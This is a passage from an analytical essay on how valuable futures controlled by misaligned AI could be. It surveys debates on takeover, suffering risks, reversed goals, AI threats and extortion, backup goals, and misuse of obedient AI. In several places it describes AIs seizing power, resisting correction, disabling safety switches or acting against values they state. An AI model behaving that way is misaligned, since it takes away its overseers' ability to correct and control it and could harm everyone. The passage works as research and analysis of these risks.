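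Even a conscious paperclip maximiser would have little use for conscious minds beyond the work they do. The matter that runs a mind could be made into paperclips instead, so the AI would build only as many workers as it needed and might turn most of them into paperclips at the end. The outcome would have some value during construction and almost none afterwards.

By contrast, an AI that wanted only to create as much pleasure as possible might bring V close to 1 if pleasure is all that matters. It would still be misaligned if its makers rejected a universe of blissful minds without love, friendship or challenges, as many people would.

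### Distorted human values

Developers train today's models largely on human writing, so a misaligned AI may have goals that people would recognise. Barnett thinks this makes paperclips an unlikely goal, although he accepts that an AI can learn human concepts without sharing human preferences.

How much value a misaligned AI achieves depends on whether the things that matter have value separately or only in combination. If an AI divides its resources equally among ten goals, and one is to create good lives, it could achieve about a tenth of the possible value. But if a good life requires pleasure, variety and contact with others all at once, an AI that leaves out one of these may achieve almost no value. An AI that gives human values the wrong weights may therefore do much better than one that has most of them right but leaves out an essential one.

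Participants in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion disagreed about whether an AI would divide its resources among different goals. One imagined an AI that spent half the universe on happiness, most of the rest on another large project, and a few planets on ordinary human wishes. By utilitarian standards, this would be about half as good as the best outcome. Another doubted that a superintelligence would remain uncertain enough about morality to divide its resources this way, and thought that resources spent on anything other than happiness would produce almost no happiness.

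The stakes in that disagreement are large. One participant calculated that using all of a star's energy to produce happiness could create at least 10¹⁵ times as much happiness as ten billion happy people living around it would have. A critic replied that ten billion is far too low, since forecasters expect Earth alone to support more than that. Still, a future that keeps ordinary human preferences could score very close to zero on a strict utilitarian scale.

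### Profit

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano discussed the intuition that people should be happy for their AI "descendants", whatever those AIs choose to do. He thought this intuition came from comparing AIs to children, though they might just as well resemble companies. For example, an automated PepsiCo could spread across the universe and pursue some strange equivalent of profit, with nothing resembling art or friendship.

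Such an AI would probably reinvest most of what it had, because each factory helps build the next. The value of the outcome would then depend on the workers' experiences. One commenter on Barnett's essay expected AIs to spend far more of their time producing than consuming, and thought fear and stress might help motivate intelligent workers. If so, a profitable economy could be full of conscious minds and still have little value, or even be worse than a lifeless universe.

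Barnett is more hopeful, because an AI that seeks profit might take satisfaction in earning it. But seeking profit doesn't require the AI to care whether its workers are happy, or even conscious. The outcome might be better if the AI had picked up the values of a company's employees as well as the company's financial targets.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, also worries about amoral profit-maximising AIs gaining most of the world's resources. The blogger favours letting AIs make most important decisions, but only after tests show that they are aligned, coherent and willing to change their values in response to good arguments. Such an AI might eventually reject the goals that a company gave it, whereas one that only maximises profit would have no reason to.

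### Minds that evolve in a simulation

Christiano also asks in his essay when people could accept handing the future to an unaligned AI. He calls an AI a "good successor" if the AI getting what it wants would be good. Whether an AI is a good successor is separate from whether it deserves moral consideration. An AI that can suffer deserves protection, but its goals might still be terrible for everyone else.

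He illustrates the idea with a scheme that he calls implausible:

1. People simulate the Earth and rerun evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours.
2. They test whether that civilisation is "nice". It passes if it would hand control to another simulated civilisation that passed the same test, rather than risk extinction.
3. If it passes, they show it the real world and give it control.

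The new civilisation would run on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than ours. It could survive an ecological disaster, and any AI it built would not think much faster than its members, which might make alignment easier.

Christiano justifies accepting the exchange with a form of the golden rule. A civilisation that follows this policy may give up its own universe, but it may also receive control of someone else's. If many civilisations did the same, each could reduce its risk of losing everything. A more selfish reason is that people might already be living in a simulation, and whoever runs it might release only those who would release others.

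The test would be hard to carry out. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, an analysis of Christiano's essay, notes that a simulated civilisation might pretend to be nice, and that people disagree about what niceness is. A commenter on the original essay objected that a complete simulation needs less computing power than the civilisation running it has, so a chain of complete simulations would keep passing control to smaller civilisations. Christiano replied that people could stop the simulation early, rerun it under different conditions and ask its inhabitants to help predict what they would do.

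The harm to the simulated beings is harder to dismiss. Evolution produced animals that feel pain, and repeating it in simulation until a suitable civilisation appeared could cause an enormous amount of suffering before anyone benefited.

Even if people could build a good successor, Christiano would strongly prefer aligned AI, because it lets them think for longer and still choose to hand over control later. He sees an unaligned good successor as a possible Plan B if alignment proves too difficult.

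The choice can be written as a comparison. Let an aligned outcome be worth 1 unit, a failed attempt at alignment m units and a good successor g units. If an attempt at alignment fails with probability r, handing over is better when

g > (1 − r) + r × m

If r is 20% and m is 0.1, the successor must be worth more than 0.82. If r rises to 60%, the threshold falls to 0.46. Handing over is therefore attractive only if alignment is quite likely to fail or the successor is nearly as good as aligned AI.

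One reader objected that a civilisation good enough to inherit the universe is already aligned in the sense that matters. Christiano uses "aligned" more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what people want. Under this report's definitions, a successor that people knowingly accept would not be misaligned, because its makers would not reject its goals. But a misaligned AI might have goals that its makers would reject and an impartial judge would value highly.

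### An AI that is soon satisfied

A misaligned AI might have a goal that requires few resources, such as preserving a particular library, solving a fixed list of problems or keeping one number in its memory as high as possible. If it could achieve its goal with a billionth of the universe, the value of the outcome would depend almost entirely on who got the rest.

If a misaligned AI took only the few resources it needed and people kept the rest, the future might be almost as good as if they had never lost control. If the AI prevented anyone from using the rest, the universe would remain nearly empty. This could happen even if the AI has no use for more resources, because it may try to stop a powerful neighbour from interfering with what it already has. An AI that is easy to satisfy is a better trading partner, but it won't necessarily trade.

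### Many AIs with different goals

Control might also pass to many AIs. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he would be happy to include unaligned AIs in the legal system and give them some control over the future. He compares them to children, who also grow up with their own values. In this world, AIs would own property and trade with people under shared laws, so misalignment need not lead to a takeover.

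Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of wanting to create good lives. If a single AI holds all the power, there is a 10% chance of a good future and a 90% chance of a nearly worthless one. If a thousand equally powerful AIs share it, about 10% of resources would go to good lives. The average is the same in both cases, but the outcome is much less uncertain with many AIs.

Trade could improve on this. AIs that want land on Earth or one famous star might trade away distant galaxies for little in return to AIs that want to fill them with minds. But if rivalry uses up 80% of everyone's resources, the share that produces good lives falls from 10% to 2%. Bentham's Bulldog also warns that future powers may use resources to compete instead of creating something valuable.

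Nobody knows how likely each of these designs is, but a few good possibilities can account for most of the average value across them. For example, if 80% of misaligned outcomes were worth nothing, 15% were worth 0.05 and 5% were worth 0.6, the average would be 0.0375, and the best 5% would provide four-fifths of it.

### Barnett's case that alignment may not matter to utilitarians

In a 2024 essay, Barnett considers three moral perspectives. The goal of total utilitarianism combined with longtermism is to fill the universe with happy beings. "Human species preservationism" prioritizes humanity's survival for its own sake. A "near-termist" view gives the most weight to people who are alive now or will be soon. Barnett thinks alignment is clearly valuable on the last two views, but finds its value unclear, and plausibly close to neutral, for a total utilitarian.

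Barnett's basic argument is that utilitarians have no special attachment to *human* preferences. AIs in control will satisfy their own preferences, whether or not these match human ones, and a utilitarian counts this as good if the AIs matter morally. A utilitarian who prefers aligned AI therefore needs a further reason, and Barnett examines two.

One possible reason is that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. Barnett doubts this, because developers would train aligned and unaligned AIs in similar ways. He also doubts that consciousness is rare. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Many theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a computer might process information in the same way. According to global workspace theory, for example, a mental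 state is conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

The other possible reason is that aligned AIs would create more conscious beings, because some humans want to do so. But few people are total utilitarians. When people create other conscious beings on a large scale, they usually do it for another purpose, such as producing meat. Many also want to preserve nature, even where a data centre full of happy minds might produce more welfare. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their wealth on themselves. A huge population of unaligned AIs, each with modest resources, might then contain more welfare than a small population of very rich humans.

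An aligned future could also be bad for the AIs. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that if people create AIs that merit moral consideration, keeping humanity safe from them without mistreating them would be extremely hard. Their argument challenges the assumption that aligned AI is automatically better from an impartial point of view, but it doesn't show that misaligned AIs would treat other AIs any better.

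Barnett's claim that preferences "get satisfied" either way also may not hold for everyone. The AIs in charge may get what they want while their workers and defeated rivals do not. Total preference satisfaction depends on how many beings exist, what they want and whether those in power care about them.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt's main objection in the comments was that most value will come from deliberate attempts to create it. He expects only a tiny fraction of the computing power in the far future to go to economic production. The minds that do this work may have some good experiences, but someone who sets out to create valuable lives can create far more value with the same resources. Whether ordinary AI workers are conscious would then matter much less than what those in control choose to build.

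Christiano made a similar point in the comments under his 2018 essay. If an AI's goal is to create some object, and the object turns out to be conscious, the result still probably won't contain much value, because nobody is trying to make the object's experiences good.

Greenblatt expects humans to do better because some will think carefully about their values, with help from much more intelligent advisers, before they use distant galaxies. People who care only about status may want land on Earth or the most attractive stars. If they hold 90% of wealth and people who want to create good lives hold 10%, the second group might buy most of the universe's computing power cheaply. In another discussion, Greenblatt guessed that if humans keep control, more than half of intergalactic computing resources will be used in ways people would endorse after this kind of reflection.

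Greenblatt also expects morally thoughtful humans to agree with each other more than with an AI that has taken power. Even two agents that both want to create good experiences may have different ideas of what is good. He thinks each could easily find the other's result a hundred times less valuable than its own for the same computing power.

Greenblatt gives rough figures comparing the value of human control and AI control with that of control by himself. Human control "only loses like 1/3 of the value", while AI control is "more like 1/9 of the value". He leaves trade out of both figures and calls them "incredibly unconfident". Taken literally, they mean human control keeps two-thirds of the value and AI control one-ninth, so human control is six times as good. If he meant that human control keeps only one-third, it would be three times as good.

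These figures are measured against what Greenblatt would value after careful thought, while the scale used here is based on the best feasible future, so they can't be placed on it directly. Someone with different values could reach a different ratio. Greenblatt also guessed that perhaps half the value of AI control would come from acausal trade. Including that trade would double the AI figure to about two-ninths, but human control might gain from it too.

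Barnett replied that an AI's selfish happiness should count as much as happiness it creates for others. That is true for a utilitarian, but it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about quantity. Ten billion people, or a few AIs, who care only about themselves will make a limited number of minds happy, while an agent that wants happy minds to exist will keep making more.

Rohin Shah supported Greenblatt with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, humans hold a thousand of them, and one of those is yours. If aligned AI gives every human value equal weight, yours gets 1/1,000. An unaligned AI holds S values drawn at random from the million, so there is an S/1,000,000 chance that yours is among them, and it gets a weight of 1/S if it is. Its average weight is

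(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1/1,000,000

Aligned AI is then a thousand times better from your point of view, however many values the unaligned AI has.

This model's result depends mostly on the random draw. If half of the unaligned AI's values came from the human thousand, your values would get an average weight of about 1/2,000, and the advantage of alignment would shrink from a thousandfold to about twofold. The dispute therefore depends again on how much human training data shapes an AI's goals.

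Barnett answered Shah by comparing AIs with future generations, whose values people cannot guarantee either. He argued that utilitarianism hardly existed as a movement 500 years ago, so it could disappear again even without AI. Shah accepted that values may drift but expected to have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AIs. He thought that feeling pleasure, pain and empathy was an important part of why some humans become utilitarians.

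Greenblatt has the better argument about where value comes from, but it is less clear that humans will use their control so well. Bentham's Bulldog compares a future optimised for the right values with one that follows a compromise among reasonable moral views, and with an "unguided" future that resembles today's world. They guess that the compromise is worth less than 10% of the optimum, that the unguided future is worth less than 10% of the compromise, and that people will probably get the unguided future if they don't hand over to reflective AIs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the optimum, this puts the value of human control below 0.01. Misaligned AI might still be much worse proportionally, but the difference would be less than 0.01.

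### What present models show

Conversations with today's models offer some support for Barnett's view that training passes on human values. In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog judged that AIs are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people, but acknowledged that they lack consistent, stable preferences. A model may give a kind answer today without any lasting goal that would guide its use of a galaxy. It can also act against values that it expresses well, as Claude Mythos 5 did in the UK AI Security Institute's test.

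In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith discusses how far alien motives make AI dangerous. He agrees that alien motives are harder to predict in new situations, but takes some comfort from how well current systems behave in situations unlike those in their training. That behavior is better evidence about whether people can build safe AI than about the value of a future in which safety has failed.

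*Foom & Doom 2* accepts that Claude seems "basically nice" and that this is some reason to feel good about current language models, but argues that future AIs will be different. One concern is a shift in training from predicting human text towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving results. An AI that learns mostly from human text might keep much of its human character, while one that learns mostly from success at difficult tasks might develop goals that have little to do with that text.

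There is also a selection effect. Greenblatt notes that if an AI has taken power, people must have failed to give it values that would stop it from doing so. Suppose 90% of advanced AIs care about others and have a 1% chance of taking over, while the other 10% are indifferent and have a 20% chance. Only about 31% of takeovers would then be by an AI that cares about others:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31

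Evidence that most models are kind is therefore weaker evidence that a model in control of the world would be.

The evidence on consciousness is even weaker. A language model learns from many human descriptions of feelings, so it could describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. Developers can also train it to claim or deny that it is conscious. Octopuses are some evidence that consciousness can arise in very different brains, but they and humans both have nerve cells and bodies that evolution shaped for survival. If consciousness depends on those features, a computer might lack it however intelligently it behaves. Bradley and Saad examine what follows if AIs merit moral consideration, but they don't establish that any do.

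Uncertainty about whether AIs are conscious may matter less than differences in how well they use resources. If AIs have a 70% chance of being conscious, their expected value is 30% lower than if they certainly were. A hundredfold difference in how well they use resources matters much more. Consciousness would decide the comparison only if its probability were very low, or if some designs were far more likely to be conscious than others.

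### How moral theories judge the designs

A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and suffering matter, can disagree sharply with someone who wants preferences satisfied or humanity preserved.

| Design | Hedonist view | Preference-based view | Human-centred view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple goal | Near zero, unless the goal is good experiences | Good if many agents share the goal | Bad unless people survive |
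| Distorted human values | From near zero to high | Good for agents whose wishes the AI respects | Better if the AI still cares about people |
| Profit | Depends on the workers' experiences | Good for the owners, uncertain for the workers | Bad unless people keep enough to live on |
| Simulated society | High if its members live well | High if they get what they want | Depends on the promises they keep |
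| Soon satisfied | Depends on who uses the rest | The AI itself needs little | Could be good if people get the rest |
| Many AIs | Depends on trade and on how many value good lives | Often better than rule by one AI | Depends on whether people keep their rights |

If satisfying preferences is what matters, the value of a misaligned outcome depends on how we count them. If one AI wants a trillion paperclips and gets them, that might be one satisfied preference or a trillion. If each agent counts once, a paperclip maximiser with 10²⁰ workers who all want paperclips could achieve an extremely good future. Barnett thinks consciousness matters less on this view, since even an unconscious agent could have preferences. People who think a universe of satisfied but unconscious paperclip makers would be worthless have a reason to reject a version of the theory that counts unconscious agents' preferences.

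People who care only about welfare can also disagree. On a total view, adding any life worth living makes the world better, while on a critical-level view, a new life does so only if its welfare is above some threshold. A vast population of slightly happy AIs could therefore be very good on the total view but worse than no population at all on the critical-level view. Bentham's Bulldog estimates that the best future by critical-level standards might achieve only about 1% of the value possible by total standards.

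On human-centred views, the value of a misaligned outcome depends first on whether people survive, which in turn depends on how much the AI cares about them and how it takes power. Barnett objects that prioritising the human species is discriminatory, because it would rule out an equally valuable AI civilisation from the start. But people can want their families, cultures and shared projects to continue without thinking that AI lives are worth less, just as parents can save their own child without claiming that other children don't matter.

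Different moral views can also lead to similar numbers. In a 2023 debate, someone who attached little importance to humanity as a species valued unaligned AI at 15% of aligned AI, assuming either was built immediately. Greenblatt's figures imply about 17%, although his reasons concern the use of distant galaxies. The agreement is probably a coincidence and shouldn't make either estimate seem more reliable.

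### What would happen otherwise

The value of a misaligned outcome also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Compared with a universe that stays empty forever, even a small amount of value is a gain. Barnett stresses that an AI that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave none behind. But if aliens would later have settled the same galaxies, the AI may prevent something better.

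Let V be the value of the AI's future, a the share of reachable resources that aliens would otherwise use, and w the value of the aliens' future if they used everything. The AI is better than an extinction that leaves no successor when

V > a × w

Suppose V is 0.1 and w is 0.3. If aliens would reach a fifth of the resources, they would create a value of 0.06, so the AI's future is better. If they would reach half, they would create 0.15, so the AI's future is worse. The two outcomes are equally valuable when aliens would reach one-third.

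Greenblatt thinks misaligned AI is considerably better than nobody ever making heavy use of the resources beyond our galaxy, but probably somewhat worse than Earth producing no spacefaring civilisation, because aliens might use those resources instead. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that if valuable alien life is likely, a worthless AI that expands through space is much worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone on Earth would die in either case, but the war would leave the rest of space available to aliens.

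## Misaligned outcomes worse than an empty universe

In the formula for the value of a misaligned outcome, the quality term q is negative when the minds an AI creates suffer more than they enjoy their lives. If enough resources go to such minds, the value of the whole future falls below zero.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides such suffering into suffering that is a side effect of some large project, suffering that someone inflicts on purpose, and suffering that arises naturally. Misaligned AI could cause either of the first two. A future with vast suffering is not necessarily worse than an empty universe, because it may contain even more happiness.

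### How an outcome falls below zero

A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to the intended ones but wrong in a way that makes the outcome very bad. *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes an AI that tries to create beings in good conditions but, because of a programming mistake or a loophole, creates them in bad ones. If its developers measured happiness by what people report, for example, the AI might fill every galaxy it reaches with minds that always report contentment, whatever they feel. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no reason to create such minds.

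A goal with its sign reversed would be worse than an empty universe. Suppose an AI contains a function V that scores every possible future by human values, and a fault makes the AI minimise V instead of maximising it. Reversing a paperclip maximiser only produces an AI that gets rid of paperclips, but the more accurately V captures what people value, the more precisely the reversed AI can find what they most dread. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky calls an outcome "hyperexistential" if it is worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

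In 2019 a bug flipped the sign of the reward while OpenAI researchers were training a language model on human ratings, and the model learned to write fluent text of the kind raters had been told to score lowest. Anyone who read the output could see the mistake. Today's models don't store their goals as a single formula that a stray fault could flip, so the more likely danger is a reversed training signal that nobody notices in time.

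Threats can lead to terrible outcomes even when every AI works as designed. Suppose one AI wants resources from another that cares about people, and threatens to create billions of suffering minds unless it gets them. Let y be the chance that the target gives in, g the threatener's gain if it does, and k the cost of carrying out the threat if it doesn't. Making the threat pays when

y × g > (1 − y) × k

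If the target will certainly refuse, y is zero and the threat is pointless. The danger is that, through misjudgement, the threatener commits to punishing a refusal and the target commits to refusing. The suffering depends on what the target cares about, since threatening to torture people would extort nothing from a paperclip maximiser.

An indifferent AI might also cause suffering as a by-product of computation. Gloor's examples include worker minds that develop technology, and detailed simulations of evolution that help the AI predict what aliens are like. Evolution has produced many minds that can suffer, which Gloor treats as weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a mind also make it able to suffer. It is unclear whether workers that suffer would perform better, but if they did, even slightly, an AI with no objection to suffering would build them.

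The amount of by-product suffering depends on how many resources the AI can spare from its goal. A paperclip maximiser gives up paperclips whenever it runs a simulation, so it has a reason to run few. An AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip gives up almost nothing, and might use much of a galaxy for research and defence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maximiser devotes 0.1% of its resources to minds with a 50% chance of being conscious and a q of −0.2. Its future is worth −0.0001. If the protector devotes 30% to the same kind of mind, its future is worth −0.03, which is 300 times as bad.

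Gloor therefore worries about AIs that are easy to satisfy, including reinforcement learners that care only about their own reward signal. But training by reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a system will care about the signal itself. Trade with an easily satisfied AI could reduce the suffering or add to it, depending on what its trading partner wants done with the AI's spare resources.

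### Could partial progress make things worse?

Near misses, reversed goals and threats are more dangerous when an AI has learned to care about conscious minds. Some people therefore worry that alignment research could do harm if it only partly succeeds.

A simple model shows when it would. Suppose developers must make the AI care about conscious minds and also know what is good for them, and that they achieve each independently with probability p. If they achieve both, the result is the best feasible future. If the AI cares about minds but doesn't know what is good for them, the result is a near miss. If it doesn't care, it ignores them and the outcome is worth zero.

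| p | Both right | Near miss | Average value if a near miss is worth −1 | Average value if it is worth −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 9% | −0.08 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 19% | −0.125 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 9% | 0.72 | 0.80 |

If a near miss is as bad as the best future is good, progress lowers the average value until p reaches 0.25, and the average stays negative until p passes 0.5. If a near miss is only a tenth as bad (−0.1), progress raises the average once p is above about 0.05.

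The milder figure seems more reasonable for most near misses. An AI that creates unhappy minds by mistake is not trying to make them suffer, so their suffering should be far less intense than it could be. It may also have absorbed enough human values to avoid torture, whereas a paperclip maximiser would have no scruples about simulating it. Learning to care about minds and learning what they like are also unlikely to be independent, since whatever teaches an AI the first will probably teach it something about the second.

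Reversed goals are the exception. If 5% of near misses are reversed goals worth −1 and the rest are worth −0.05, the average near miss is worth about −0.1, and reversed goals account for about half of that. This supports Gloor's suggestion that researchers should work first on the failures with the worst results, for example by comparing how badly different methods of giving an AI values would go wrong. Researchers can lower the risk from near misses this way without giving up on alignment.

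### Designing AI to fail less badly

*Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* uses the engineering distinction between redundancy and fail-safes. Redundancy means duplicating an important part, as with a spare generator, while a fail-safe limits the damage once something has failed, as a fire suppression system does. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher on cooperation between AIs, has proposed a fail-safe for an AI's goals, which he calls a backup utility function.

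Gloor describes a general approach in which developers give the AI an ambitious main goal and a simpler backup goal that is less likely to end badly. If the main goal fails certain safety criteria, the AI switches to the backup. It is hard to choose criteria that people with different values can accept and to make sure the AI switches at the right time. A mistake that corrupts the main goal might also corrupt the safety check, and an AI already pursuing the wrong goal has a reason to disable the switch.

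False alarms can offset most of a backup's benefit. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a future worth 1 and a 2% chance of one worth −1. A backup that raises three-quarters of the bad cases to zero adds 0.015 to the average value. If it also goes off by mistake in 3% of the good cases and reduces them to zero, it subtracts 0.012. The backup is still worth having, but the net gain is only 0.003.

Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. An AI that maximises V fails this test because a single reversal would make it minimise V, and because a blackmailer could learn from it exactly what to threaten.

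One apparent fix, which Yudkowsky thinks would fail, is to add a decoy, W, to the AI's original goal, V, so that its goal becomes U = V + W. The decoy ranks some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. A reversed AI would then cover the universe in paper, and blackmailers would threaten to do the same. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would realise the event is likely only because W singles it out, and would leave W out of its successor's goals.

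Yudkowsky prefers an early AI that carries out limited tasks and has no complete description of human values, especially of what people would consider worse than death. It would avoid large side effects of any kind unless its operators had approved them. If people trained it on examples, they would label death and everything worse simply as "bad". Reversing its goals would then produce nothing worse than paperclips. Yudkowsky admits that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. But he thinks fates worse than death are a much smaller target, so developers can keep their designs far from them.

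Modern language models make this harder. They learn from human writing, which describes many kinds of cruelty, so they contain the information Yudkowsky wanted to leave out. Developers may still be able to keep it out of the models' goals, but that protects less than leaving it out of the models entirely.

Research on threats still includes a version of the decoy, called a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* lists several papers on it, by Oesterheld among others. A surrogate goal is something harmless that an AI adopts so that others will threaten that instead of what it really values. An AI that faces real threats has a reason to keep such a goal, because deleting it would redirect the threats to what it really values. But this works only if threateners believe the goal is real and expect to gain as much by targeting it.

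Some recent work applies fail-safe thinking to existing models. In *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) presented research on training language models to have properties that would make them fail less severely if they remain misaligned.

### Tomasik's 52% and Vinding's use of it

There are far fewer estimates of these dangers than of extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that suffering risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. Their comparison covers any future with astronomical suffering, including futures that people control and futures with more happiness than suffering, so it does not give the probability of a misaligned outcome worse than an empty universe.

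One of the few relevant estimates comes from Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. His *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions* gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. He warns that most of his figures are quick, intuitive guesses. One reason for his uncertainty is that a human-controlled future might contain far more minds. He gives a 72% chance that human-inspired space colonisation, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents.

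The 52% measures his confidence about which future has less suffering, not how large the difference is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 52% chance that human control reduces suffering by ten units and a 48% chance that it adds one. They would expect human control to reduce suffering by about 4.7 units, and would strongly favour it despite the near-even odds.

An earlier version of the question asked what the forecaster would believe after thinking about it for another ten years. *My beliefs* lists two answers, 65% and 5%, which appear to be Tomasik's and Pablo Stafforini's respectively. Stafforini kept the 5% in *My beliefs, updated*, yet gave only a 10% chance that human-inspired space colonisation would "cause net suffering". One explanation is that he expects people to create more suffering than an uncontrolled AI would, but also much more happiness. Someone who cares about both could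 then prefer human control despite expecting it to bring more suffering.

Vinding (2024), in *Thoughts on AI pause*, uses Tomasik's figure to criticise how people talk about AI doom. They tend to assume that losing control to AI is bad and keeping control is good, which Vinding thinks is not even approximately true. Human moral failings and competition could also produce terrible futures, and he considers avoiding those roughly as urgent as avoiding terrible AI-controlled ones. He does not oppose campaigning for a pause in AI development, but he doubts that it is among the best ways to reduce suffering and would rather people worked directly on preventing the worst outcomes.

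One person's quick guess is weak evidence that the odds are close to even. But Vinding's main point doesn't depend on the number. The value of preventing a takeover depends on what people would do with the control they kept, and a probability of "doom" doesn't account for that.

### How much weight suffering should get

Let −1 stand for a future with as much suffering as the best feasible future has happiness, counting the number of minds and the intensity and duration of what they feel. If suffering and happiness count equally, a 2% chance of this future cancels a 2% chance of the best one:

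0.02 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = 0

If suffering counts five times as much, the same 2% cancels a 10% chance of the best future:

0.02 × (−5) + 0.10 × 1 = 0

The weight should be counted only once. If someone placed a future on the scale by asking which gambles they would accept, its position already reflects the weight.

A small chance of a very bad outcome can make an average negative. The invented mix of misaligned outcomes in the previous section had an average value of 0.0375. If two percentage points of probability move from worthless outcomes to outcomes valued at −1, the average falls to 0.0175. If suffering is also weighted five times as heavily, the average falls to −0.0625, which makes misaligned AI worse on average than an empty universe.

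On the symmetrical view, suffering and happiness of equal size cancel out. People routinely accept pain for something better, as when they undergo a difficult operation to gain years of good life. If any amount of suffering outweighed all happiness, a wonderful civilisation with one miserable member would be worse than no civilisation, which most people find hard to believe.

People with suffering-focused views reply that the operation benefits the same person it hurts, whereas victims of torture get nothing from other people's bliss. Nobody in an empty universe misses out on happiness, but a tortured mind is badly off. Some of these views give suffering a high but finite weight. Tomasik leans towards a threshold, where minor pains hardly matter but no amount of pleasure can outweigh the most extreme ones. On that view, a 2% chance of such suffering would outweigh any chance of the best future,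 and even that future would be worse than an empty universe if it contained extreme suffering.

The factor of five could also come from facts about minds. Most people would refuse to endure an hour of the worst torture for an hour of the greatest pleasure, which suggests that pain can be more intense than pleasure. Evolution may explain the difference, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in one fatal injury but can rarely gain as much from one meal or mating. An AI that designs minds would not have to keep that imbalance. Someone who gives equal weight to equally intense pain and pleasure could therefore use a factor of five for minds like ours and a factor close to one for minds that can feel pleasure as intensely as pain.

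## Existential risk that remains if AI is aligned

The risk that remains if AI is aligned depends on who controls it and what they want. Aligned AI might end the period in which humanity could destroy itself, but a small group could use it to take permanent power over everyone else. Even if nobody does, people who are free to choose might use AI to build a future far worse than the best one they could have built.

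### Aligned to whom?

Developers could build an AI that obeys its owner, one that obeys only within the limits of law and public decisions, or one that acts on good values of its own.

AI that obeys its owners is as dangerous as the worst person who owns a powerful system. Companies still have a reason to build it, because customers will pay more for an assistant that does whatever they ask.

An AI that follows the law would refuse to help with a murder or a coup, whoever gave the order. But it can be no better than the law. Legislators have not foreseen everything an advanced AI could do, countries' laws conflict, and a leader who controls parliament and the courts can rewrite the laws. An AI that follows public decisions might also help a majority mistreat people, or digital minds, who have no vote.

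An AI with good values could refuse an order that was legal but terrible. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, sees two other advantages. The AI would give better advice, as an honest adviser serves a president better than a crony does, and if it did take control, it might use that control for something worthwhile. But developers may get the values slightly wrong, and the AI may then resist correction. MacAskill would therefore like AI to be unsure about morality and to want to find out what is good, so that it could correct a mistaken starting point. He expects companies to prefer predictable models that avoid controversy. Under the definitions used here, an AI with good values is aligned only if its makers meant it to refuse some of their orders.

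The conditional risk of the aligned case is an average over these designs. The figures below are invented.

| What the AI does | Share of aligned futures | Chance of existential catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys its owner | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Follows law and public decisions | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Acts on its own good values | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.105 |

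On these figures the risk is 10.5%, about twice the 5% in the first section's table. It would be 15% if every AI obeyed its owner and 5% if every AI followed the law, even though developers would have solved technical alignment equally well in both cases.

### Why better obedience could mean more misuse

In 2023 the philosopher Simon Friederich argued that fully aligned AGI, which "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is", could give a few people far more power than any existing technology. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung combine this with the usual argument about AI takeover. They use "AGI" for AI that is much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. The combined argument runs roughly as follows:

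1. A misaligned AGI that could overpower humanity might well do so, because power helps with almost any goal.
2. The more reliably an AGI follows its operators' intentions, the less likely this is.
3. A reliable AGI gives its operators the power to overpower everyone else.
4. Some operators would use that power.
5. An unreliable AGI would be little use to them, because they could not count on it to carry out a long plan.
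6. So making AGI more obedient lowers the risk of AI takeover and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Step 3 assumes that the AGI serves only some people. If it served everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be no outsiders for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this, so they deny that alignment raises the risk of misuse by definition, but they think it often does in practice, because the methods that give a model good goals can also replace them with bad ones. Developers typically train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and a small amount of further training can undo the result. Ordinary users can only search for prompts that get past the safeguards, but anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can retrain it or alter its internal states directly.

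Step 5 is weaker than it looks, because a single act of misuse may be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. An AGI too erratic to run a dictatorship might still follow one instruction to design a pathogen. Partial alignment could then combine the dangers of aligned and misaligned AI, because the AI would obey well enough to be used as a weapon but not well enough to be safe. Lasting domination, however, probably does require an AI that keeps adapting as its operators' wishes change. If an AI shares its operators' goals only at the start, they may lose control of it before they have carried out their plan.

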